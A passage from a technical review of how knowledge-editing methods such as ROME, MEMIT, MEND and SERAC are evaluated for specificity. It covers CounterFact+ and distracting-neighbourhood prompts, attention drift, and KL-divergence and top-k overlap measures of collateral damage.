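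One control that could help separate the two causes is to give the edited model a false sentence about another French speaker, whom the edit did not touch, and see how far the score falls. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report no such test. Their KL divergence results, which compare the edited and unedited models prompt by prompt, show the same sharp deterioration for ROME and MEMIT but do not separate the causes either.

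The edited model can itself write the added sentence, which falsely states that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and that output then becomes part of the context for what follows. The test is therefore relevant even though few users would begin a prompt that way. A passage on French cinema might mention Darrieux's mother tongue and turn to another actor in the next sentence, much like the situation CounterFact+ tests. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not examine dialogue or longer conversations, where such mentions could accumulate. They also point out that they found this failure by inspecting outputs by hand, which is laborious and would be hard to scale up.

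### Naming the subject without the false sentence

Several later tests use questions about a different property of the edited subject. These questions name the subject but leave out the new answer, so copying from the prompt cannot explain a failure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, call their version "other attribution". For each subject, they picked a random unrelated relation from WikiData and had GPT-4 write a question about it. If the edit turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a soccer player, the question is which country he represents in sport, and the edited model should answer as it did before.

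They made 804 such items from CounterFact records and tested seven editors on GPT-J. After ROME edits, 78.9% of the predictions were unchanged, and after MEMIT edits 86.8%. Yao and colleagues conclude that current methods "excel" at this test. That seems generous for ROME, which changed about one prediction in five on facts that the edit had no reason to affect. On the ordinary neighbourhood prompts, by the same measure, it changed only about one in sixteen. (The two tests differ in more than the subject, since one asks questions and the other gives the beginnings of sentences.)

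*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), which uses the term "specificity failure" for damage that appears when the edited subject is in the context, turns the idea into a comparison of two answers. For another relation $r'$ of the edited subject $s$, the model passes if

$$P^*(o_{\text{true}}\mid s,r')>P^*(o_{\text{new}}\mid s,r')$$

where $o_{\text{true}}$ is the correct answer for $r'$ and $o_{\text{new}}$ is the answer that the edit installed for the original relation. This should be an easy test, because the two candidates often belong to different categories. After a question about Grant Hill's country, "soccer" is not even the right kind of answer. A model that nevertheless prefers it has a severe case of a loud fact. Milder damage, such as a switch to the wrong country, can go unnoticed, as with any score that looks at only two answers.

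*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) evaluates the model's response instead and reports two rates. The over-editing rate is the share of responses that give the edit's new answer to a question about another relation. The unchanging rate is the share of responses that agree with the model's response before the edit. The rates may not add up to 100%, because a response can also change to a third answer. Together they distinguish an edit that makes the model repeat the new answer where it doesn't belong from one that disturbs its knowledge of the subject more generally.

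Questions about the edited subject must be chosen more carefully than questions about neighbours, because some of the subject's other facts should change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* gives the example of replacing Biden with Trump as president of the United States. The First Lady should change with the president, but the capital, currency, language and continent should stay the same. The paper uses the stable facts to constrain its editor, but still scores specificity with the standard neighbourhood prompts.

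All three tests use questions about the subject itself, so they show whether an edit has spread from one of the subject's properties to another, but not whether it has spread to other people and places mentioned in the same text. The hackathon prompt tested this by naming the Louvre and then asking about Obama, without giving the answer away. None of these papers turned that form of prompt into a scored test.

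### The distracting-neighbourhood test

Many later studies used CounterFact+ under a different name. Yao and colleagues adopted its prompts in the same year and called the test "distract neighbourhood" (later papers also write "distract neighbor"). They again used 804 items from CounterFact. One prompt contains the statement that Windows 98 was a product of IBM, followed by a question about who developed Windows Media Center.

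Yao and colleagues define locality as the share of predictions that the edit leaves unchanged, instead of checking whether the old answer is more probable than the new one. The table shows their results for GPT-J in per cent. The neighbourhood column comes from their main CounterFact experiment.

| Editor | Ordinary neighbourhood prompts | Distracting neighbourhood | Other facts about the subject |
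|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 1.0 | 9.5 | 12.9 |
| T-Patcher | 8.4 | 17.6 | 91.5 |
| MEND | 93.8 | 33.0 | 73.5 |
| SERAC | 98.9 | 39.2 | 99.5 |
| ROME | 93.6 | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| IKE | 35.6 | 66.0 | 84.1 |

The four editors that score above 90% on ordinary prompts do much worse on distracting ones. ROME drops 43 points, MEMIT 37, and MEND and SERAC about 60 each. This supports the CounterFact+ result with another measure and more editors.

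Fine-tuning comes last here but first on CounterFact+ because the two papers use the name FT-L for different methods. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the layer without the clamp, which limits the damage in the version that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested.

An editor can fail this test without changing any of the model's weights, as SERAC does. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory, and a classifier decides whether a new input concerns one of them. If so, a small second model answers in place of the original. A prompt that opens with the edited sentence probably triggers the classifier, so the small model also answers the question about the neighbour. The last column fits this explanation, because SERAC left 99.5% of predictions unchanged on questions about the subject's other properties, which name the subject but do not state the edit.

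IKE also does not change the model's weights. It places the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, so every test prompt already contains the edit. Yao and colleagues describe its performance as relatively stable, but its score rises by 30 points, and the scores of fine-tuning and T-Patcher (which adds new neurons to the last layer) also rise. The 804 items are a different sample from the main experiment, which may explain some of these increases. The scoring could explain more, because if the unedited model is also given the distracting sentence and copies the false answer, an edited model that gives the same false answer counts as unchanged.

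Scoring by unchanged predictions gives the unedited model 100% by definition, so its errors on CounterFact+ don't have to be subtracted from the result. But if the added sentence has already misled the unedited model, this score can't show that the edit also pushes the model toward the same wrong answer. Such prompts are common for GPT-J, which passes only 63% of CounterFact+ before editing.

Yao and colleagues released their code and data through EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that other studies, including *Precise Localization of Memories*, use to run editors. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of the pitfalls of knowledge editing, reuses both of their tests for single edits. Its example of a distracting prompt is "Windows 11 is a product of Google. Office 365, developed by". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* combines the distracting-neighbourhood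 test with its comparison of other relations and applies both to more recent models.

CounterFact+ and CounterFactPlus are different tests. CounterFactPlus usually means a set of 1,031 CounterFact items, from the paper by Yao and colleagues, that test whether a model can reason with its new fact. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. A CounterFactPlus question asks which city he lived in as a student, and the right answer is now Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. An editor could do well on one test and badly on the other, because CounterFactPlus measures whether the edit has spread to its consequences and CounterFact+ measures whether it has left unrelated facts unchanged.

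Many evaluations still use only the original prompts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), for example, describes these prompts as a stress test of whether an edit stays confined. But on GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit lowers the score on them by only two points, compared with 38 points when the prompt first restates the edit.

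## Why naming the subject brings the damage out

The matrix that ROME edits processes every token the model reads, but the edit has almost no effect until the model reaches the edited subject's name. This follows from the formula for the edit.

### How the weight change depends on the subject

All these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. ROME edits the second of the MLP's two weight matrices, $W$. The vector that enters $W$ is the key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value.

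Meng and colleagues make an edit in three steps. They have the model read the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the key at the last token of the name each time, and average the results to get $k_*$. Next they search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the output of $W$ at that token. Finally, they choose a new matrix $\hat W$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

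$$\hat W = W + (v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions are common among ordinary keys. The effect of the edit on any other key $k$ follows directly:

$$\hat Wk-Wk = p(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad p(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The edit adds the same vector, $v_*-Wk_*$, at every token, scaled by $p(k)$. This scale is exactly 1 at the subject's own key, and at a key where it is 0.01, the output moves by one hundredth as much.

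For most keys $p$ is small, because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that ordinary keys share. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that if ordinary keys follow a normal distribution, ROME's update minimizes the total variance of the extra output it adds for them. If we rescale $C$ to be the average of $kk^\top$ instead of the sum, the average of $p(k)^2$ over ordinary keys is $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. The average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ over the same keys equals the number of components in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. For a subject whose key has a typical value of $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, $p$ is therefore usually around $1/\sqrt{16384}$, or 0.008.

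The keys of other subjects might be less ordinary than this. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) computed $p$ for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models. The values clustered tightly around zero, and more tightly in larger models, but a few pairs had values far from zero. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

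Hu and colleagues take such pairs as a sign that the two facts are closely related, but they are surprised to find "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" among them. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end the same way. GPT-J's MLPs run alongside the attention heads instead of after them, so the MLP in the first layer has no information about earlier tokens, and two names with the same last token have identical keys there. ROME edits GPT-J in a later layer, where the key also reflects the rest of the name.

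### What a neighbourhood prompt can reach

The prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" contains no token whose key resembles Danielle Darrieux's, so the edit adds only a tiny multiple of its vector at each token and the model's answer hardly changes. If a sentence about Darrieux comes first, the edit adds nearly the whole vector at the last token of her name, and attention can carry it to every later token. The mention has to come before the answer because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones.

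For a single ROME edit, then, the standard neighbourhood test mostly measures how far $p$ is from zero for similar subjects. That is a real form of damage, and the test would catch a pair like Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. It can also catch the accumulated effect of many edits. As Hu and colleagues show, the total change at an unrelated key $k_j$ after $n$ edits is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i$$

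where $k_{e_i}$ is the key of the $i$-th edited subject and $\delta_i$ is the vector that edit adds. Each term may be tiny, but thousands of them can add up, which fits the collapse of ROME's NS to about chance after 10,000 successive edits.

Fine-tuning has no comparable safeguard, because a gradient step combines the keys of all the tokens in the edit prompt, including "mother tongue" and "is", which also appear in the neighbourhood prompts. This probably explains why FT-L's damage on GPT-2 medium was visible in prompts that didn't mention the subject.

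A mention of the subject does not always trigger the edit in full, because the key at the last token of the name also depends on the words before it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's key in GPT-J in an edit prompt and in a rephrased version, over 500 cases. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The sentence that CounterFact+ puts in front of the test prompt repeats the edit prompt almost word for word, so the subject's key there should be close to $k_*$. A passing mention in a different kind of sentence may do less damage.

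Changing the language weakens the trigger much more. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured the same coefficient $p$ in Llama-3.1-8B between the English key of an edited fact and its key in other languages. The coefficient peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. A Hindi prompt that names the subject of an English edit could therefore miss most of the damage, for the same reason that a prompt without the subject does.

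### How the new answer reaches the next question

The edit acts at the subject's name, and attention heads carry its effect to the end of a question about someone else, where the model gives the wrong answer. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. Meng and colleagues had already proposed that models recall facts this way, with MLPs in the middle layers supplying what the model associates with a subject and attention in higher layers copying it to the last token of the prompt.

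In February 2025, Pinzheng Wang and colleagues showed in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* that an edit also disturbs the copying. After an edit, some attention heads at the last token give too much weight to the edited subject. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift.

They found it by tracing how the damage spreads through GPT-J after ROME edits. They ran the edited model on distracting-neighbourhood prompts, which open with the edited sentence as in CounterFact+, and stored the outputs of its MLPs and attention heads. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts and swapped in some of the stored outputs, for one token and six layers at a time. The edit itself lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 percentage points. Swapping in MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points. Swapping in attention outputs at the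 last token, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two drops add up to more than 5.26 points, which makes sense if they measure the same damage at two stages of its path through the model.

Wang and colleagues next used KL divergence to measure how much each edit changed the attention weights at the last token. The more the weights had changed, the more probable the new answer tended to be, with a correlation of 0.49 on distracting-neighbourhood prompts and 0.62 on questions about the subject's other attributes. On the distracting-neighbourhood prompts, the correlation was somewhat higher (0.55) for the largest change in any single head's weight on the subject's last token, but almost zero (0.01) for the size of the edit's change to the hidden vectors. The attention correlations are moderate, and a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the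 variance.

The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the attention weights. Wang and colleagues kept the edit but replaced the attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model with those the unedited model had used on the same prompt. On the distracting-neighbourhood task, this lowered the new answer's probability by 54.0% and raised the right answer's by 28.6%. Part of the new answer's remaining probability comes from the copying that unedited models also do.

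CounterFact+ left open whether the subject's name alone triggers the new answer or the edit encourages copying from the added sentence. A finer version of the experiment bears on this question. Wang and colleagues restored only one value per head, the raw score that links the last token to the last token of the subject's name. This changed the probabilities about as much as restoring all the attention weights. Lowering the weight on the name can only leave more weight for the other tokens, including the new answer in the added sentence. Most of the drift's effect therefore seems to come from the name. The questions about the subject's other attributes also support this, since they never contain the new answer.

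### Why an edit attracts attention

ROME's search for $v_*$ rewards any vector that makes the new answer likely after a prompt about the subject. A vector can do this by making attention heads give the subject more weight. The search does not penalise that extra weight when the text moves on to another subject. The random texts that ROME uses all come before the subject, and the extra term meant to preserve the model's general understanding of the subject uses only the prompt "[subject] is a".

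Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by making 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL while preventing the search from exploiting changes in attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 0.95. For these facts, the score on distracting-neighbourhood prompts was 56.0% before editing, 16.0% after ordinary ROME and 40.3% after the restricted version. For the other half, the restricted version also did less damage, but its edit success was only 71.4%, against 98.4% for ordinary ROME. So ROME often relies on attracting attention to make difficult edits work, but it also attracts attention when editing facts that don't require it.

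Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, describe a related problem, in which edited models give the new answer far too much probability on complex tasks such as multi-step reasoning. They also blame editing methods' focus on the direct link between a prompt and its new answer.

Attention can also bring back the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found heads in later layers of edited models that carry the original knowledge to the last token, which helps explain why some prompts make an edited model revert. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) points out that neither line of work explains how a successful edit suppresses the old answer in ordinary use.

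### Results on larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested single edits on 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half from a similar set built from WikiData. They used GPT-4 to remove test questions whose answers the edit might legitimately change. The table gives NS in per cent, on the standard prompts and on the same prompts with the edited sentence in front. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

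| Model | Editor | Standard prompts | Edited sentence in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 82.43 | 61.99 |
| | ROME | 80.26 | 30.42 |
| | MEMIT | 81.42 | 38.00 |
| | PMET | 81.49 | 39.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 87.17 | 64.25 |
| | ROME | 82.19 | 52.21 |
| | MEMIT | 82.52 | 30.55 |
| | PMET | 81.10 | 32.12 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | None | 80.62 | 58.34 |
| | ROME | 72.67 | 8.84 |
| | MEMIT | 77.45 | 16.22 |
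| | PMET | 74.18 | 7.41 |

(Another table in the paper gives 30.55% for MEMIT on GPT-J, but that row repeats the Llama-3 results.)

The GPT-J results closely match those from CounterFact+. Relative to the unedited model, ROME loses 2 points on the standard prompts and 32 when the edited sentence precedes them, while MEMIT loses 1 and 24. On questions about the subject's other attributes, ROME's score also falls, from 79.7% to 11.9%.

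On Llama-3-8B, all three editors score between 81% and 83% on the standard test. With the edited sentence placed before the prompt, ROME scores at least 20 points higher than the other two. ROME's drop on this test also varies widely by model, from 7 points on Llama-2-13B and 12 on Llama-3-8B to 50 on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the study. These results are no reason to expect larger models to be safer to edit.

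The damage does not appear on every data set either. ROME's scores on all 21,919 CounterFact records were much the same as in the table. But on 2,532 records from zsRE and a set of recent facts, its score with the edited sentence in front fell only from 35.4% to 31.8%. The unedited model was already failing almost two-thirds of those prompts.

Whether the damage shows also depends on the question that follows the edited sentence. Wang and colleagues put the edited sentence before questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, and concluded that performance on unrelated tasks also degrades. Their results support this mainly for GPT-NeoX-20B, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with ROME and to 64.7% with PMET. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy barely changed, from 74.1% to 74.4%. A prompt that names the subject can therefore still miss the damage if the new answer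 is not a plausible reply to the question.

Editors that ROME's formula doesn't apply to can fail the same test. WISE scored 67.1% on GPT-J with the standard prompts and 5.9% with the edited sentence in front. As with SERAC, the edited sentence probably opens the gate to the memory that holds the edits. MEND scored 5.4% with the edited sentence in front, but its 11.8% on the standard prompts had already revealed the damage.

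### An improvement the standard test hardly registers

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for $v_*$. The penalty applies to any head that gives the subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit, and it pushes that head's attention weights back towards their original values.

With ROME on GPT-J, SADR raised the score with the edited sentence in front from 30.42% to 49.35%, which recovers about 60% of what the edit had cost. The standard score rose only from 80.26% to 80.86%, and each of those figures has a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. Anyone using only the standard prompts would have little reason to think that the two versions differed. (The same penalty raised WISE only to 12.7% and MEND to 7.4%, so most of their damage probably has other causes.)

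People also saw a difference, though a smaller one. Nine annotators compared texts from models edited with and without SADR, using 20 pairs per setting. With ROME, they preferred the SADR text for specificity 28% of the time and the text from ROME alone 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. The prompts were about the edited fact and did not go on to another subject, so this was a weak test of the damage SADR targets.

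Ordinary ROME does more damage than ROME with SADR but would get a higher combined score on the standard tests. Meng and colleagues calculate this score as the harmonic mean of edit success, paraphrase success and NS. On these figures, ordinary ROME scores 92.3 and ROME with SADR scores 91.6, because SADR lowers paraphrase success from 99.58% to 96.36%, which outweighs its small gain in NS.

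## Measuring change in the whole output distribution

Better prompts reveal damage that the standard prompts miss, but the Neighbourhood Score still uses only two of the 50,257 probabilities that GPT-2 gives after each prompt. An evaluator can instead compare all the probabilities before and after the edit, and this comparison needs no reference answers.

### KL divergence

The usual measure for this comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $P(w)$ for the probability that the unedited model gives to token $w$ after some prompt, and $P^*(w)$ for the edited model's probability. The divergence is

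$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example of the Paris museum, where "Paris" fell from 0.60 to 0.30 and "Vatican" rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the four terms are

$$0.60\ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.30}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.20}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.30}+0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.20}\approx 0.38$$

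The prompt passes the two-answer test with nothing to show for the change, while the KL divergence is clearly above zero. (The last term treats all other tokens as one. This can only lower the result, so the full sum would be 0.38 nats or more.)

The divergence is an average over tokens sampled from the *unedited* model. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability before the edit to its probability after. A divergence of 0.38 means that these tokens keep, on a geometric average, about 68% of their old probability, since $e^{-0.38}\approx 0.68$.

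KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the edited model first, the museum example gives 0.53 nats instead of 0.38. The difference can be much larger when an edit promotes a token that was almost impossible before. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.30 and all the others shrink in proportion. The divergence is 0.36 nats with the unedited model first and 2.15 with the edited model first. If the token had started at one in a billion, the first figure would still be 0.36, but the second would be 5.6.

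The version with the unedited model first measures how much of the model's old behaviour the edit has displaced. It hardly depends on how unlikely a new answer was before the edit. Papers on editing generally use this direction to score locality. It suits the idea that nothing else should change, but it is less sensitive than the reverse direction to a new answer that appears where the unedited model would never have given it.

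### A training term before it was a score

Editors used KL divergence to limit damage before evaluators used it to measure damage on neighbourhood prompts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced MEND and defined an editor as local if the average KL divergence between the original and the edited model is small on unrelated inputs. They also trained MEND's auxiliary network on this quantity. At each training step, the network makes an edit, and the loss it has to reduce is

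$$L=c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{e}}+L_{\text{loc}}$$

Here $L_{\text{e}}$ is small when the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question, $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the KL divergence on an unrelated input, and $c_{\text{edit}}$ sets the balance between them.

MEND's training procedure samples the unrelated input independently of the edit. In the MEND paper's example, the edit concerns the prime minister of the UK and the unrelated question is about Messi's team. Penalising changes on such inputs probably gives little protection to close neighbours, which would help explain MEND's poor Neighbourhood Score.

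ROME has its own KL term. During the search for the vector that will produce the new answer, this term penalises changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", so that "The Louvre is a" should still lead to "museum". Meng and colleagues call this "controlling essence drift". The altered model comes first in the divergence, so the term heavily penalises shifting probability to continuations that were very unlikely under the original model.

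### Neighbourhood KL

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues turned the divergence into a locality score called Neighbourhood KL. They compute the divergence for the next token after each neighbourhood prompt, with the unedited model's distribution as the first argument, and average it over the prompts. Lower scores are better. The table gives their results for single edits, in millionths. CounterFact+ is the version of the test that puts the edited sentence before each prompt.

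| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | FT-L | 14 | 14 | none |
| | ROME | 1.6 | 25 | 16-fold |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 7.2 | 9.5 | 1.3-fold |
| | ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 22-fold |
| | MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 31-fold |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.6-fold |
| | ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 5-fold |
| | MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 11-fold |

These results support the earlier finding that ROME and MEMIT do most of their damage when the prompt mentions the edited subject. They need no separate correction for copying, because the measure already compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. FT-L's divergence barely rises, so the added sentence does not inflate the measure for every editor.

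On the standard prompts, editors with similar Neighbourhood Scores can have very different Neighbourhood KL. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scores 76% and MEMIT 77%, but ROME's KL divergence is about five times MEMIT's.

The two scores do not always rank the editors in the same order. On CounterFact+, FT-L has the best Neighbourhood Score on all three models and the lowest divergence on GPT-2 medium and GPT-J. But on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's divergence is slightly lower, at 9.0 millionths against 9.5 for FT-L, and the 99% intervals do not overlap (8.8 to 9.1 and 9.3 to 9.7). Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues write that the most specific editor switches to FT-L on CounterFact+, which is true except when specificity is measured by divergence on GPT-2 XL.

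KL divergence measures how much the output changed, regardless of where the probability went, so it can disagree with the Neighbourhood Score. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT and FT-L move the distribution by about the same amount, but MEMIT moves more of it towards the new answer. Its Neighbourhood Score on these prompts is 32%, against 38% for FT-L, and its average gap between the old and the new answer is −0.06, against 0.01. An evaluator who wants to know whether the new answer is leaking still needs a score that measures the new answer specifically.

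### Why the reported values are so small

A divergence of a few millionths of a nat would normally mean that the output distribution had barely changed. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is $D$ nats, the total probability that has moved from some tokens to others is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For the museum example the limit is 0.44, and the actual amount was 0.40. For ROME's divergence of 33 millionths of a nat on GPT-2 XL, the limit is 0.004.

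But far more probability than that moved on these prompts. On CounterFact+, the old answer's probability minus the new answer's averaged 0.08 for the unedited GPT-2 XL and −0.38 after ROME's edits, a swing of 0.46. Even if the old answer lost exactly what the new one gained, at least 0.23 of the probability must have moved. By the same inequality, the average divergence must be at least 0.11 nats, more than 3,000 times the reported value. The published numbers therefore cannot be the sum over the vocabulary that the paper's formula describes.

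The likely explanation is a software default. The code that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues released uses PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. PyTorch's function for computing the divergence, *KLDivLoss*, averages the terms over every element by default instead of adding them up. According to its documentation, this setting "doesn't return the true KL divergence value". The documentation for an earlier version describes the same default.

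If the published values are averages over the vocabulary, multiplying them by roughly 50,000 recovers the sum:

| Model | Editor | CounterFact (nats) | CounterFact+ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | ROME | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| | MEMIT | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| | MEMIT | 0.05 | 0.5 |

These values are consistent with the swing in the gap and similar in size to divergences that other researchers report. The rescaling is still an inference from the sizes of the numbers, since the paper does not mention averaging over tokens.

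The issue does not affect comparisons between editors on one model, or between these three models, because their vocabularies are almost the same size. It would matter when comparing these values with results from a newer model. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so averaging over tokens would make the same damage look two and a half times smaller than on GPT-2.

### Top-k overlap

A divergence in nats is hard to interpret, and Liu and colleagues propose a simpler companion to it. Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ tokens that the unedited model considers most likely after a prompt, and $S_k^*$ the same set for the edited model. Then

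$$\text{top-}k\ \text{overlap}=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

If eight of the ten most likely tokens are the same before and after the edit, the top-10 overlap is 80%. Top-1 overlap, averaged over many prompts, is the share of prompts on which the most likely token stayed the same.

Overlap ignores the order and probabilities of the tokens within the set. If a model gives "Paris" 0.98 and "Rome" 0.01, and an edit swaps the two, the top-2 overlap is still 100%, although the model will now almost always answer "Rome" and the KL divergence is 4.4 nats. Liu and colleagues' argument is therefore too strong when it says that agreement on the top tokens implies a bounded divergence in the part of the distribution that matters most for generation. Top-1 overlap detects this change, but it has a threshold like the one in the Neighbourhood Score. In the museum example, "Paris" and "Vatican" both ended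 at 0.30, so a shift of 0.01 would decide whether the first choice counts as changed.

Reporting results for several values of $k$ gives a better picture than reporting only one. Liu and colleagues use 1, 5 and 10, and regard the choice of $k$ as a way to make the test harder or easier.

### Weakening an editor's protection step by step

To find out whether these measures respond to damage, Liu and colleagues needed edits with known differences in how well they protect other knowledge. They used the penalty built into MEMIT, which chooses its weight change $\Delta$ to minimise

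$$\sum_{i}\big\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the key $k_i$ of each edited subject produce the desired output $m_i$. The second sum runs over keys $k_j$ from ordinary text, and $\|\Delta k_j\|$ is how far the edit moves the layer's output for each one. A larger $\lambda$ keeps these outputs closer to their old values.

They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, once for each of five values of $\lambda$, from 100 times the usual setting down to one hundredth of it. They used a single batch because edits made in sequence would gradually shift the keys and obscure the effect of the penalty. Across the five runs, the average movement at ordinary keys in the seventh layer rose about 2,000-fold, from 0.00017 to 0.356. The scores on the neighbourhood prompts changed as follows (all in per cent except the divergence).

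| Penalty, relative to usual | NS | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| × 100 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| × 10 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| × 1 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| × 1/10 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| × 1/100 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the Neighbourhood Score fell by 2.6 points and top-1 overlap by 21.3, while the divergence grew 37-fold. At the usual setting, MEMIT changes the model's most likely token on almost a quarter of the prompts but lowers the Neighbourhood Score by only 1.6 points compared with the unedited model.

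The divergence changes most when the penalty is raised above its usual setting. Making the penalty ten times stronger cuts the divergence by 70%, whereas making it a hundred times weaker adds only about 28%. Someone tuning MEMIT by the Neighbourhood Score would see a gain of 1.5 points from the tenfold increase and might not adopt it. The tables for this experiment leave out how many edits succeeded at each setting, so they don't show whether the stronger penalty makes more edits fail.

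Liu and colleagues conclude that the existing scores correlate weakly with the strength of the penalty, but their own results show a stronger correlation for the Neighbourhood Score. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of settings and is 1 if two measures put all the pairs in the same order. On Llama-3, KL divergence and the overlaps reach 1.00 and the Neighbourhood Score reaches 0.87. With six rows, 0.87 means that only one pair is out of order: the unedited model and the run with the strongest penalty. The Neighbourhood Score orders the five edited versions correctly, both on Llama-3 and on the other two models in the study. On CounterFact, the exact-match score is the one that correlates weakly, at 0.20.

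The Neighbourhood Score's problem here is therefore its resolution, and its severity depends on the model. The next table gives each score at the strongest and weakest penalties, again on CounterFact.

| Model | NS | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.7 → 87.1 | 0.015 → 0.552 | 95.4 → 74.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8 → 68.4 | 0.012 → 1.116 | 95.6 → 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.5 → 68.5 | 0.029 → 1.391 | 92.4 → 53.8 |

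Top-1 overlap changes eight times as much as the Neighbourhood Score on Llama-3, but only a little more than twice as much on Qwen, where the Neighbourhood Score's 17-point fall is hard to overlook. A wider range is also useful only if it is large relative to random error, and Liu and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores.

The case against the old score is much stronger on zsRE. Token accuracy under teacher forcing rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. On Qwen, it rose from 38.6% before editing to 46.5% at ten times the usual penalty, then fell to 23.9% at the weakest setting. At the usual setting, accuracy was still higher than before editing, even though the edited model's top token matched the unedited model's on only 13.2% of the questions.

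### What the penalty can and cannot validate

The experiment treats penalty strength as the ground truth for locality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not uniquely determine final specificity" but argue that it is reasonably correlated with locality in practice.

One of their own results shows that penalty strength is an imperfect measure of disturbance. With zsRE edits to Qwen, the divergence peaked at 5.018 nats with a tenth of the usual penalty and fell to 4.755 with a hundredth, which lowered its τ to 0.73. Top-1 overlap kept falling, from 5.6% to 4.5%. Over the same step, the movement at ordinary keys grew about sixfold in the fourth layer but shrank in the sixth, seventh and eighth, so there was no single amount of disturbance to compare the scores against.

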